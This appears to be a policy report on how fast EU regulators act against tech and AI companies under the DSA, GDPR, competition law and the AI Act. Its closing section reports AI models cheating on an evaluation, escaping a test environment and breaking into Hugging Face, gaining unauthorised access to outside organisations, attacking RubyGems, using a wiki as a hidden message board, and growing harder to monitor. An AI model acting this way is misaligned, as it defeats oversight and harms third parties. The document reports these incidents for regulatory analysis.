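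On 18 December 2023 the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, formerly Twitter. It examined illegal content, the manipulation of information, the design of the blue checkmark, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. On 12 July 2024 it sent X preliminary findings on the last three. On 5 December 2025, in the first non-compliance decision under the Act, it found X in breach on all three and fined it €120 million (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

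The checkmark had once meant that Twitter had verified who owned an account. X sold it to anyone, without meaningful identity checks, which made it easier to impersonate people and defraud users. The Commission also found X's advertisement database unreliable and hard to search, and said that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

The Commission's case against X took 718 days, 511 of them (almost 17 months) after the preliminary findings. Some of that time went on X's defence, but it is hard to see why the question of the checkmark took so long, since anyone could buy one and see how it worked. Chan (2025), in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, reports that the decision risked renewing tensions with Washington over free speech. That may have made the Commission more cautious, though this can't be established from the dates alone.

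After the decision, X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would address the checkmark breach, and 90 for the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission then had another month to respond. X's duties under the Act had begun in late August 2023, so even if X used these periods and then complied immediately, it would have been in breach for about two and a half years.

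In *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), the campaign network EDRi welcomed the decision as proof that the law "can bite". But the Commission left open the questions about illegal content and manipulation. These concern far more serious harm than a misleading badge, and violations are harder to prove because the Commission has to show that the platform's safeguards were inadequate. In January 2026, it extended the investigation to X's recommender system and opened a new one into the chatbot Grok.

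X challenged the fine in the General Court in February 2026, alleging a superficial investigation, serious procedural errors and violations of its rights of defence. The Court does not appear to have decided the case.

### Deadlines for GDPR cases from 2027

EU Regulation 2025/2518 now sets time limits for cross-border GDPR investigations. An authority normally has 15 months, and can take another 12 in a particularly complex case, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. Straightforward cases handled through a simpler form of cooperation have a limit of 12 months. Authorities can also settle some complaints early, for instance if a company has belatedly answered someone's request for their data.

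The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. It covers only new complaints and investigations, so the first 15-month limits will expire in July 2028 and the first extended ones a year later. It does not cover purely national cases, so proceedings like those against Clearview would not benefit.

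Of the four Irish investigations, only the one into Instagram took about 15 months. The WhatsApp investigation would have met the extended limit of 27 months, while the TikTok and LinkedIn investigations would have exceeded it by 14 and 47 months. The new limits should therefore shorten the longest investigations most, but they are still long for a product that spreads quickly. The hypothetical service that gains 10 million accounts in six weeks would reach 142.5 million account-months of exposure after 15 months and 262.5 million after 27, even if somebody complained on launch day and the company stopped as soon as the investigation ended.

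Lawyers who advise companies expect the regulation to change enforcement considerably. Matheson, an Irish law firm, says that differences between national procedures and delays in handling complaints have caused systematic failings, which the new rules are meant to address. Arthur Cox (2025), another Irish firm, expects them to "fundamentally reshape" cross-border enforcement. But during the negotiations, noyb argued that the deadlines were too long and the procedure so complicated that it could slow cases down.

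The Commission often misses its own targets in infringement cases, which gives some support to the sceptics. Unlike those targets, the GDPR deadlines are binding, but an authority with too few investigators will either miss them or investigate less thoroughly.

### Whether faster decisions would be less fair

Companies often object that regulators have treated them unfairly, and a faster procedure could give them less time to answer. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and ... unenforceable" (The Next Web, 2024). The complaint about due process is weak, because Clearview did not object to the decision when it could and so lost its right to appeal. In France, it ignored every opportunity to defend itself.

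Clearview's British appeal makes a better case for delaying enforcement. If the company had deleted UK residents' photographs in 2022 and then won its appeal in 2023, it could not easily have restored them. Clearview argued in October 2026 that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A court can reasonably postpone an irreversible step until it has heard an appeal. It has less reason to let the company collect more photographs in the meantime, because the company could resume collecting if it won.

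Courts also annul fines over procedure. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the housing company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long. A Berlin court ended the case in 2021 because the authority had not linked the breach to a particular person in the company. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the Court of Justice held that an authority does not have to identify such a person before fining a company, and the case went back to the German courts.

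In both the Clearview and Deutsche Wohnen cases, the first judges overturned the regulator's decision on a disputed point of law that higher judges later decided differently. A longer investigation would probably not have prevented either annulment. More time may well help in cases that depend on complicated facts, such as whether a platform's recommender system spreads illegal content.

Appeals can also take longer than the investigation. WhatsApp challenged the data protection board's role in its 2021 fine, and the General Court refused to hear the case. In February 2026, four and a half years after the fine, the Court of Justice ruled that the company could sue the board and sent the case back to the General Court. The new deadlines do not apply to courts.

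A regulator can give a company the chance to defend itself within months. In the French Clearview case, 95 days passed between the report setting out the accusations and the fine, including the time allowed for a written defence and a hearing. Clearview did not defend itself, and a company that did would have needed longer. But even twice that time would be about six months, a small part of the 74 months that passed before the Irish authority's draft decision on LinkedIn.

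## Emergency orders by regulators and what they achieved

A regulator can get quick results by seeking a temporary stop before it has finished investigating. In August 2024 the Irish data protection authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed within days to stop using the disputed posts. By contrast, the same authority took 74 months to draft its decision on LinkedIn. European authorities have sought temporary stops against several AI products since 2023, and most of the companies changed something within about a month. The changes did not always last, and some covered only part of the practice.

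### The legal powers

Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities ban a company's use of personal data. In cross-border cases the lead authority normally decides, but Article 66 lets any authority concerned act alone in exceptional circumstances, when people's rights need urgent protection. Such an order applies only on that authority's own territory and lasts at most three months. To extend it, the authority has to ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent decision, which the board should make within two weeks.

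In July 2023 Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, used Article 66 to ban Facebook and Instagram from showing Norwegians advertisements based on tracking their behaviour. From 14 August its authority fined Meta 1 million kroner a day (roughly €90,000 at the time). On 27 October the board told the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Meta began asking users to consent to the advertising or pay for a subscription. Hamburg's authority had also used Article 66 in 2021, over WhatsApp's sharing of data with Facebook, but the board found that it had demonstrated neither an infringement nor urgency.

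Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 also allows the Irish authority, if it sees an urgent need to act, to ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's use of data.

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order interim measures against a very large platform once it has opened proceedings. It can do so only if the platform appears to have committed an infringement and the risk of serious damage to users makes the matter urgent. The Commission can also accept commitments the company offers, make them binding, and fine the company if it breaks them.

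Competition law has a similar test, except that the serious and irreparable harm must be to competition. If a company disobeys an interim order, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. Both tests resemble the one the Court of Justice applies to member states, but here the Commission makes the decision itself, without first going to court.

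### Italy's block on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop using the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no apparent legal ground for collecting so much of it to train the model, and did not check users' ages. It also noted that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so the Garante could act without waiting for a lead authority or using Article 66 of the GDPR.

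OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It had published more information about its training data and added a form that let people across Europe object to their data being used for training. New users in Italy had to give their date of birth, and existing users had to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent.

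Italy's block on ChatGPT was easy to get around. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks rose. The order also did little at first for people whose data OpenAI had already used for training, because the same model kept running everywhere else. They benefited only from the conditions the Garante attached to ChatGPT's return.

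In December 2024, after finishing its investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. By then Italians had been using the revised service for almost three years, so the temporary order had more effect on the product than the final decision did.

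### Italy's block on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its chatbot app on 10 January 2025, and by the end of the month the app was among the most downloaded in the world. On 28 January the Garante asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored that data. The two firms behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante banned them from using the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

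The DeepSeek app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. But people who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website remained reachable, so the order did not end DeepSeek's use in Italy. OpenAI had blocked Italy from its own servers, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could not make DeepSeek do the same.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which obliges them to review such reports. This shifts the dispute to companies with offices in Europe, but they decide whether to remove the app.

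DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. The authority had objected that the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it can invent information, and it closed the case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings. The company was evidently willing to deal with an Italian regulator when the demand was small.

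### Pausing AI training in Ireland

X began training Grok on Europeans' public posts on 7 May 2024, but began offering them an opt-out only in mid-July. In early August the Irish authority applied to the High Court under section 134, the first time it had used this power. On 8 August, 93 days after the training began, X promised the court that it would suspend its use of the posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August. In September X made the promise permanent, and the authority ended the case.

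X's promise covered less than three months of Europeans' public posts, and the court never decided whether using them to train Grok was lawful. In April 2025 the authority opened a full inquiry into the practice.

Meta planned to begin training AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June 2024. On 6 June the privacy group noyb complained in 11 countries and asked the authorities to use Article 66. On 14 June, before any authority had issued an order, Meta agreed to the Irish authority's request to postpone the training. No posts were used for the planned training while the pause lasted.

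Meta started the training on 27 May 2025, 335 days later than planned. In the meantime the European Data Protection Board had issued an opinion accepting that companies can sometimes train AI on personal data without consent. Meta had also given users clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time to object. Four days before the training began, a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an injunction, and Hamburg's authority then dropped its own urgent procedure.

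People disagree about whether the pause succeeded. If Meta needed consent, as noyb argues, the Irish authority only postponed a violation. If Meta did not need consent, better notices and an easier way to object were about the most the authority could properly have obtained. Timing mattered in either case, because a company cannot easily remove what a model has learned from posts, even if it deletes its copies of them.

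### TikTok Lite's rewards

In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that this would encourage addictive use, particularly among children.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks before launching any feature that could critically affect those risks. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its assessment for its rewards programme, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings, announced that it intended to suspend the programme, and gave TikTok two days to object. TikTok suspended the programme itself on 24 April. It later committed to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to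 launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after it opened proceedings.

TikTok gave up fairly little, since the programme was new and ran in only two countries. Commitments can take much longer when the product matters more to the company or the problem is harder to fix. For example, the Commission opened a case on TikTok's database of advertisements in February 2024, sent preliminary findings in May 2025 and accepted commitments in December 2025, according to eucrim.

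### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Two recent orders concern access to WhatsApp. They protect competition between chatbots rather than their users' rights, but they are useful evidence of how fast European authorities can act against an AI company.

On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced new terms that excluded rival chatbots from WhatsApp, leaving only its own, Meta AI. The terms applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to chatbots already on the service. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) explains that the authority was already investigating Meta AI's place in WhatsApp and opened a procedure for interim measures on 25 November. Twenty-seven days later, on 22 December, after hearing Meta, the authority ordered the company to suspend the terms in Italy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business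 solution terms*.

Meta obeyed the order only in Italy. Hirst (2026), in *Meta sticks with AI chatbot ban, with carveout for Italy*, reports that by 9 January Meta had told developers their chatbots could keep serving Italian phone numbers while it blocked them elsewhere.

The Commission took about six months to impose interim measures on Meta. It opened its investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta its objections in February, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). On 4 March Meta let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to the ban. The Commission had to send a second set of objections in April and held a hearing on 5 May, according to PPC Land. Meta also offered a month of free access in May, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order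 to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. A company can therefore prolong the procedure with partial concessions, because the authority has to assess each of them.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The Commission's competition chief, Ribera, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order would last until the end of the investigation or June 2029, whichever came first. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*, 34 days after the order and 179 days after Meta had removed it. OpenAI's own preparations may have taken up some of the 34 days.

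*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's objection that some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free. The objection is fair on cost, because Meta may never recover three years of fees even if it wins. Ribera answered that Meta only had to return to the terms it had applied until January. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May.

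The Commission had last used its power to issue emergency orders in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. It has reason to be careful. In 2001 it ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicines, to license its system to competitors, but the EU court suspended the order within months, according to the law firm Steptoe. Yet caution can also be harmful when a market changes quickly. Ribera conceded that slow action in the past may have let dominant technology companies become too entrenched to challenge.

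### Sexualised images made with Grok

On 29 December 2025, X offered its users a feature for altering photographs of real people with Grok, according to The Independent. Users could have the chatbot undress people, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Grok posted many of the results publicly on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. Using AI, it classified 12,995 (65 per cent) as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The New York Times (2026) made its own, more conservative estimate, which covered only images of women. An earlier analysis, which *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* attributes to a Bloomberg report, covered a single day in late December.

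| Study | Period | All images | Sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days, 29 December to 8 January | 4.6 million | About 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
| The New York Times | 9 days | 4.4 million | At least 1.8 million, of women |
| Analysis reported by Bloomberg | 24 hours in late December | Not given | Up to 6,700 an hour |

With such a large sample, chance would move CCDH's total by only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 sampled images, giving a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. CCDH's definition of "sexualised" affects the total more than chance does. It included anyone in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Viewers also cannot tell from an image alone whether the person consented or exists, so the 3 million are not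 all violations. Even if only a tenth were, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

| Date | Step | Days since 29 December |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | Commission tells X to keep its internal documents on Grok | 10 |
| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users | 11 |
| 14 January | X adds technical restrictions | 16 |
| 26 January | Commission opens formal proceedings | 28 |
| 17 February | Irish data protection authority opens an inquiry | 50 |
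| 23 November | Two US attorneys general sue | 329 |

Also in January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X made its main changes before the Commission opened proceedings, so those proceedings cannot have caused them. The threat of action, the blocks in Asia and the public outrage may have contributed, but the timing does not show which of them did.

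X stopped Grok worldwide from altering photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, but it blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they are illegal. The separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people after 14 January (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). Some of these may have been old, but people were also sharing instructions for getting round the restrictions. The enforcement delay is therefore 16 days for the most visible practice on X, and at least several months if Grok's other services are included.

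The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it submitted a risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess.

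If she is right, the breach closely resembles TikTok's missing assessment, over which the Commission threatened a suspension within days. The Commission does not seem to have ordered interim measures over Grok. By the time it opened the case, X's restrictions had made urgency harder to argue, although the reports about the separate app gave it grounds to try. Vergnolle also describes intense US government pressure to weaken enforcement of the Act, but there is no direct evidence that this affected the case.

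The investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, 311 days after it began. The Commission's first case against X, which ended in a fine in December 2025, took 718 days. Vergnolle doubts that the EU's new ban on AI-made intimate images will help much if the Commission does not enforce the rules it already has. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes the American lawsuits, which accuse Elon Musk's companies of avoiding safeguards when they designed Grok. Neither case has produced a ruling.

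### The cases compared

In four of the eight cases, the company changed its practice without a binding order. For these, the table gives the time from launch to the promise, request, threat or formal investigation.

| Case | Launch to order | Order to change | What the company changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 120 days | 1 day | Blocked Italy, then returned with better notices, an objection form and age checks | Block lasted 28 days; the revised service continued |
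| DeepSeek, Italy | 20 days | App left the stores a day before the order | No longer offered the app in Italian stores | Website stayed reachable |
| Grok training, Ireland | 93 days, to X's promise | Same day | Stopped using posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024 | Yes, but only for those posts |
| Meta AI training, Ireland | 12 days before launch, on request | Same day | Postponed the training | Began 335 days late |
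| TikTok Lite, Commission | Under a month, to the threat | 2 days | Suspended the rewards, then withdrew them | Yes, through binding commitments |
| WhatsApp, Italy | 68 days | At most 18 days | Exempted Italian phone numbers | Commission later extended its own case to Italy |
| WhatsApp, Commission | 237 days | 34 days, for ChatGPT | Restored free access | So far; appeal pending |
| Grok images, Commission | 28 days, to the investigation | X had acted 12 days earlier | Restricted images of real people | Partly |

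The table probably makes emergency action look more effective than it usually is. It lists well-known cases, which would not include companies that quietly refused a regulator's request.

### Why some companies stopped quickly

Whether a company obeys an emergency order may depend more on what it stands to lose in Europe than on where its offices are. OpenAI had no EU office in March 2023, but it wanted Italian customers and obeyed the Garante within a day. X, Meta and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Dublin, within reach of the authorities, yet X only partly fixed Grok. Clearview, which ignored the orders against it, says it has no EU customers.

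An emergency order is also more likely to work if the company can switch off the disputed feature without damaging the rest of its product. TikTok could remove the rewards and keep the app. This is not enough by itself, because Clearview could have stopped collecting photographs at any time. X could also have removed image editing, but it kept the feature and added filters, which are harder to supervise. Anyone can open TikTok Lite and see whether the rewards are gone, but to check a filter, a regulator has to try many requests and repeat them after every update.

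Several of the fastest authorities could act alone. The Garante had no lead authority to wait for in the ChatGPT case, and the Italian competition authority obtained its result on WhatsApp five months before the Commission did. But a national order may protect only one country, as when Meta exempted Italian phone numbers and kept its rivals out everywhere else. Acting alone also does not guarantee results. Each authority that fined Clearview acted alone, and the Commission can decide the Grok case without any other regulator's consent.

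A missing document was enough for the Commission to act against TikTok, and this low threshold of proof saved months. Vergnolle's findings suggest that the Commission could have acted on similarly limited proof against X, so the threshold cannot explain why the TikTok case took days and the X case has taken most of a year. In the TikTok case, the Commission set a two-day deadline and announced what it would do when the deadline passed.

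A regulator that acts on limited proof will also sometimes stop a lawful practice. The damage is small if the company can resume, as Meta did with its AI training, and larger if a competitor has taken its place in the meantime. A regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the order narrow and setting an end date, as the Commission did for WhatsApp.

X, Meta and TikTok acted without a binding order, but they had reason to think that one might follow. That expectation depends on how often regulators use their powers. Before the WhatsApp order, the Commission had not imposed interim measures in a competition case for more than six years. Ribera announced that it would impose them again "if similar circumstances arise".

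## What the AI Act's own powers add

The regulators who acted quickly against chatbots and online platforms used data protection, platform and competition law. They could not use the AI Act, because most of its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. In the four months since, the AI Office has asked more than 30 companies for information, but it does not seem to have ordered any of them to change or withdraw an AI model.

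### When each duty became enforceable

The Act's duties start on different dates, and at first authorities could not enforce the earliest ones. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, postponed some duties and added new bans.

| Duty | Applies from | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Penalties from 2 August 2025, investigation procedures from 2 August 2026 |
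| Duties of developers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Same day |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Same day |
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Same day |
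| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Same day |

The gap was longest for the original bans, at 18 months. Penalties started six months after the bans did, but the Act's procedures for investigating a system and taking it off the market started 12 months after the penalties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission announced 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for prohibited practices. Hungary's facial recognition law took effect about ten weeks into the gap.

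An early ban can still do some good, because companies that want to obey the law will drop the practice and people can try to rely on the ban in a national court. But a ban without an enforcer does little to stop an operator that intends to continue. Even now, fines may not help much against governments, because the Act lets each member state decide how far its own public bodies can be fined.

Developers of general-purpose models had a year to adapt before the Commission could act against them, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but their developers may have replaced most of them by then.

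### How a national authority can stop a system

Most AI systems fall under the market surveillance authority of a member state. *Article 79*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, gives the procedure for a system that may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The authority checks whether the system complies with the Act | None |
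| Correction | The authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system | At most 15 working days for the company to act |
| Provisional measure | If the company fails to act, the authority bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country | None |
| Objections | Other states and the Commission can object | Three months, or 30 days for a banned practice |

If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in the other states must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, Article 81 of the Act gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for a banned practice.

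On paper, this procedure is fast. A company that uses all of its 15 working days could lose access to the national market about three weeks after the authority finishes its evaluation. If nobody objects, the measure could extend to the whole EU about three months after that, or one month for a banned practice. The regulators who fined Clearview had no such mechanism, and each of their orders protected people in only one country.

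The evaluation is the weak point because it has no deadline, just as most data protection cases so far have had none. Under the EU's general product rules, the company also has a right to comment before an authority orders anything, and it normally gets at least ten working days to do so. In an urgent case, the authority can act first.

Until December 2027 the procedure will also be of limited use, because the authority checks a system only against the duties that already apply. At present these are mainly the bans and the transparency rules. If a company sells a hiring program it has never tested for bias, the authority cannot yet order it to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Anyone the program treats unfairly would have to rely on the GDPR or equality law.

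### What the AI Office can do about a model

The AI Office has four main powers over general-purpose models, and each has its own article in the Act.

**Requests for information.** Under *Article 91* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission can demand the documents that developers must keep about their models, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must include a deadline and a warning about fines for misleading answers.

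**Evaluations.** *Article 92*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the AI Office to test a model if information requests don't yield enough information, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it.

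Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding.

The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or fails to carry out a requested measure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 101* requires the Commission to show intent or negligence, send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response.

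The Commission has no deadline for any of these steps. In its first case against X under the Digital Services Act, it issued a fine almost 17 months after its preliminary findings.

### What it can do about a system

The AI Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of many complete AI systems, of which the model is only one part. The Office has sole responsibility under the Act if the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions, including systems that police forces, border authorities or banks develop themselves.

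The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems. It can also inspect a company's premises in the EU, order the company to preserve data and make the company's commitments binding. If the company disobeys, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalties for model developers, but does not set a rate or list the reasons for imposing them.

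The AI Office is the single authority in charge, so it does not have to negotiate draft decisions with regulators in other countries, as the Irish data protection authority must. But if the AI Office delays, no national authority can act in its place under the AI Act. A national authority can only ask the AI Office to look into the matter, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to block ChatGPT in one day by acting alone. It could still do that, because the AI Act leaves its GDPR powers intact, but an Italian market surveillance authority could not do the same under the AI Act.

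### Which steps can work as interim measures

The closest power in these articles to the Digital Services Act's interim measures is a national authority's provisional measure. It takes effect before other states have given their views, but the authority must first conclude that the system breaks the AI Act. Interim measures under the Digital Services Act require only an apparent breach and an urgent danger. The Italian authority issued its order against ChatGPT 21 months before it announced the result of its investigation.

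The AI Office can use the same provisional measures against the systems it supervises. It has to notify the national authorities before restricting a system in their markets, but it doesn't need their consent. These measures, together with daily penalties, are probably its best way to stop a product quickly.

The Commission's position is less certain with models. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to reduce systemic risk only after an evaluation, but restricting or withdrawing a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that it may restrict a model before evaluating it. A developer would probably reply that the most drastic measure cannot require less evidence than a milder one. No court seems to have decided the question. Even if the Commission is right, it can enforce the measure only through a fine, after preliminary findings and a hearing.

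Binding commitments may work faster than any order. The AI Office can now combine threats with such commitments, as the Commission did in the TikTok Lite case. Its threats must be credible, which depends partly on the possible fines. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives two limits for one-off fines, the higher of which applies.

| Breach | Maximum | For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion |
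|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €700 million |
| Most other duties for AI systems | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| Duties of model developers | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| Misleading information about a system | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| Disobeying the AI Office over a system | 5% of average daily turnover, per day | About €1.4 million a day |

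Small companies that break the rules on AI systems face the lower amount instead, but the fines for model developers have no such exception. The fine for a banned practice can be larger than any under the GDPR, where the cap is 4 per cent of turnover. But in this example, a company would have to disobey the AI Office for more than seven months before the daily penalties exceeded €300 million.

### The AI Office's first four months

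The AI Office would start using its new powers over models with a team of 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Omnibus requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources but does not specify how many staff it needs.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Office had asked developers of advanced models how they prevent theft of the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than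 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but the Act's fines for misleading answers cover formal requests, so a company risks less by being evasive in informal talks.

Several safety incidents tested this approach. In July, two OpenAI models trying to cheat on an evaluation escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer.

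In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the code-sharing service RubyGems in May. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The company had sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and without that date outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did.

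On 11 September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By mid-October the AI Office had sent formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information. Its questions included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

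The Commission may not have the power to punish such incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same question. The Act exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. That exemption would be a weaker defence for a model already on sale, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol.

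The AI Office does not seem to have started an evaluation under Article 92 or opened a case that could lead to a fine. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing both companies' models since September, so the EU is not relying only on the companies' answers. In an open letter, three campaign and research groups, along with members of the European Parliament and scientists including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves.

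Four months is too short to call the AI Office slow, and it has good reason to collect information before testing a model. If the answers to its formal requests are insufficient, it can evaluate the models. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, without waiting for those answers.

### Whether national authorities are ready

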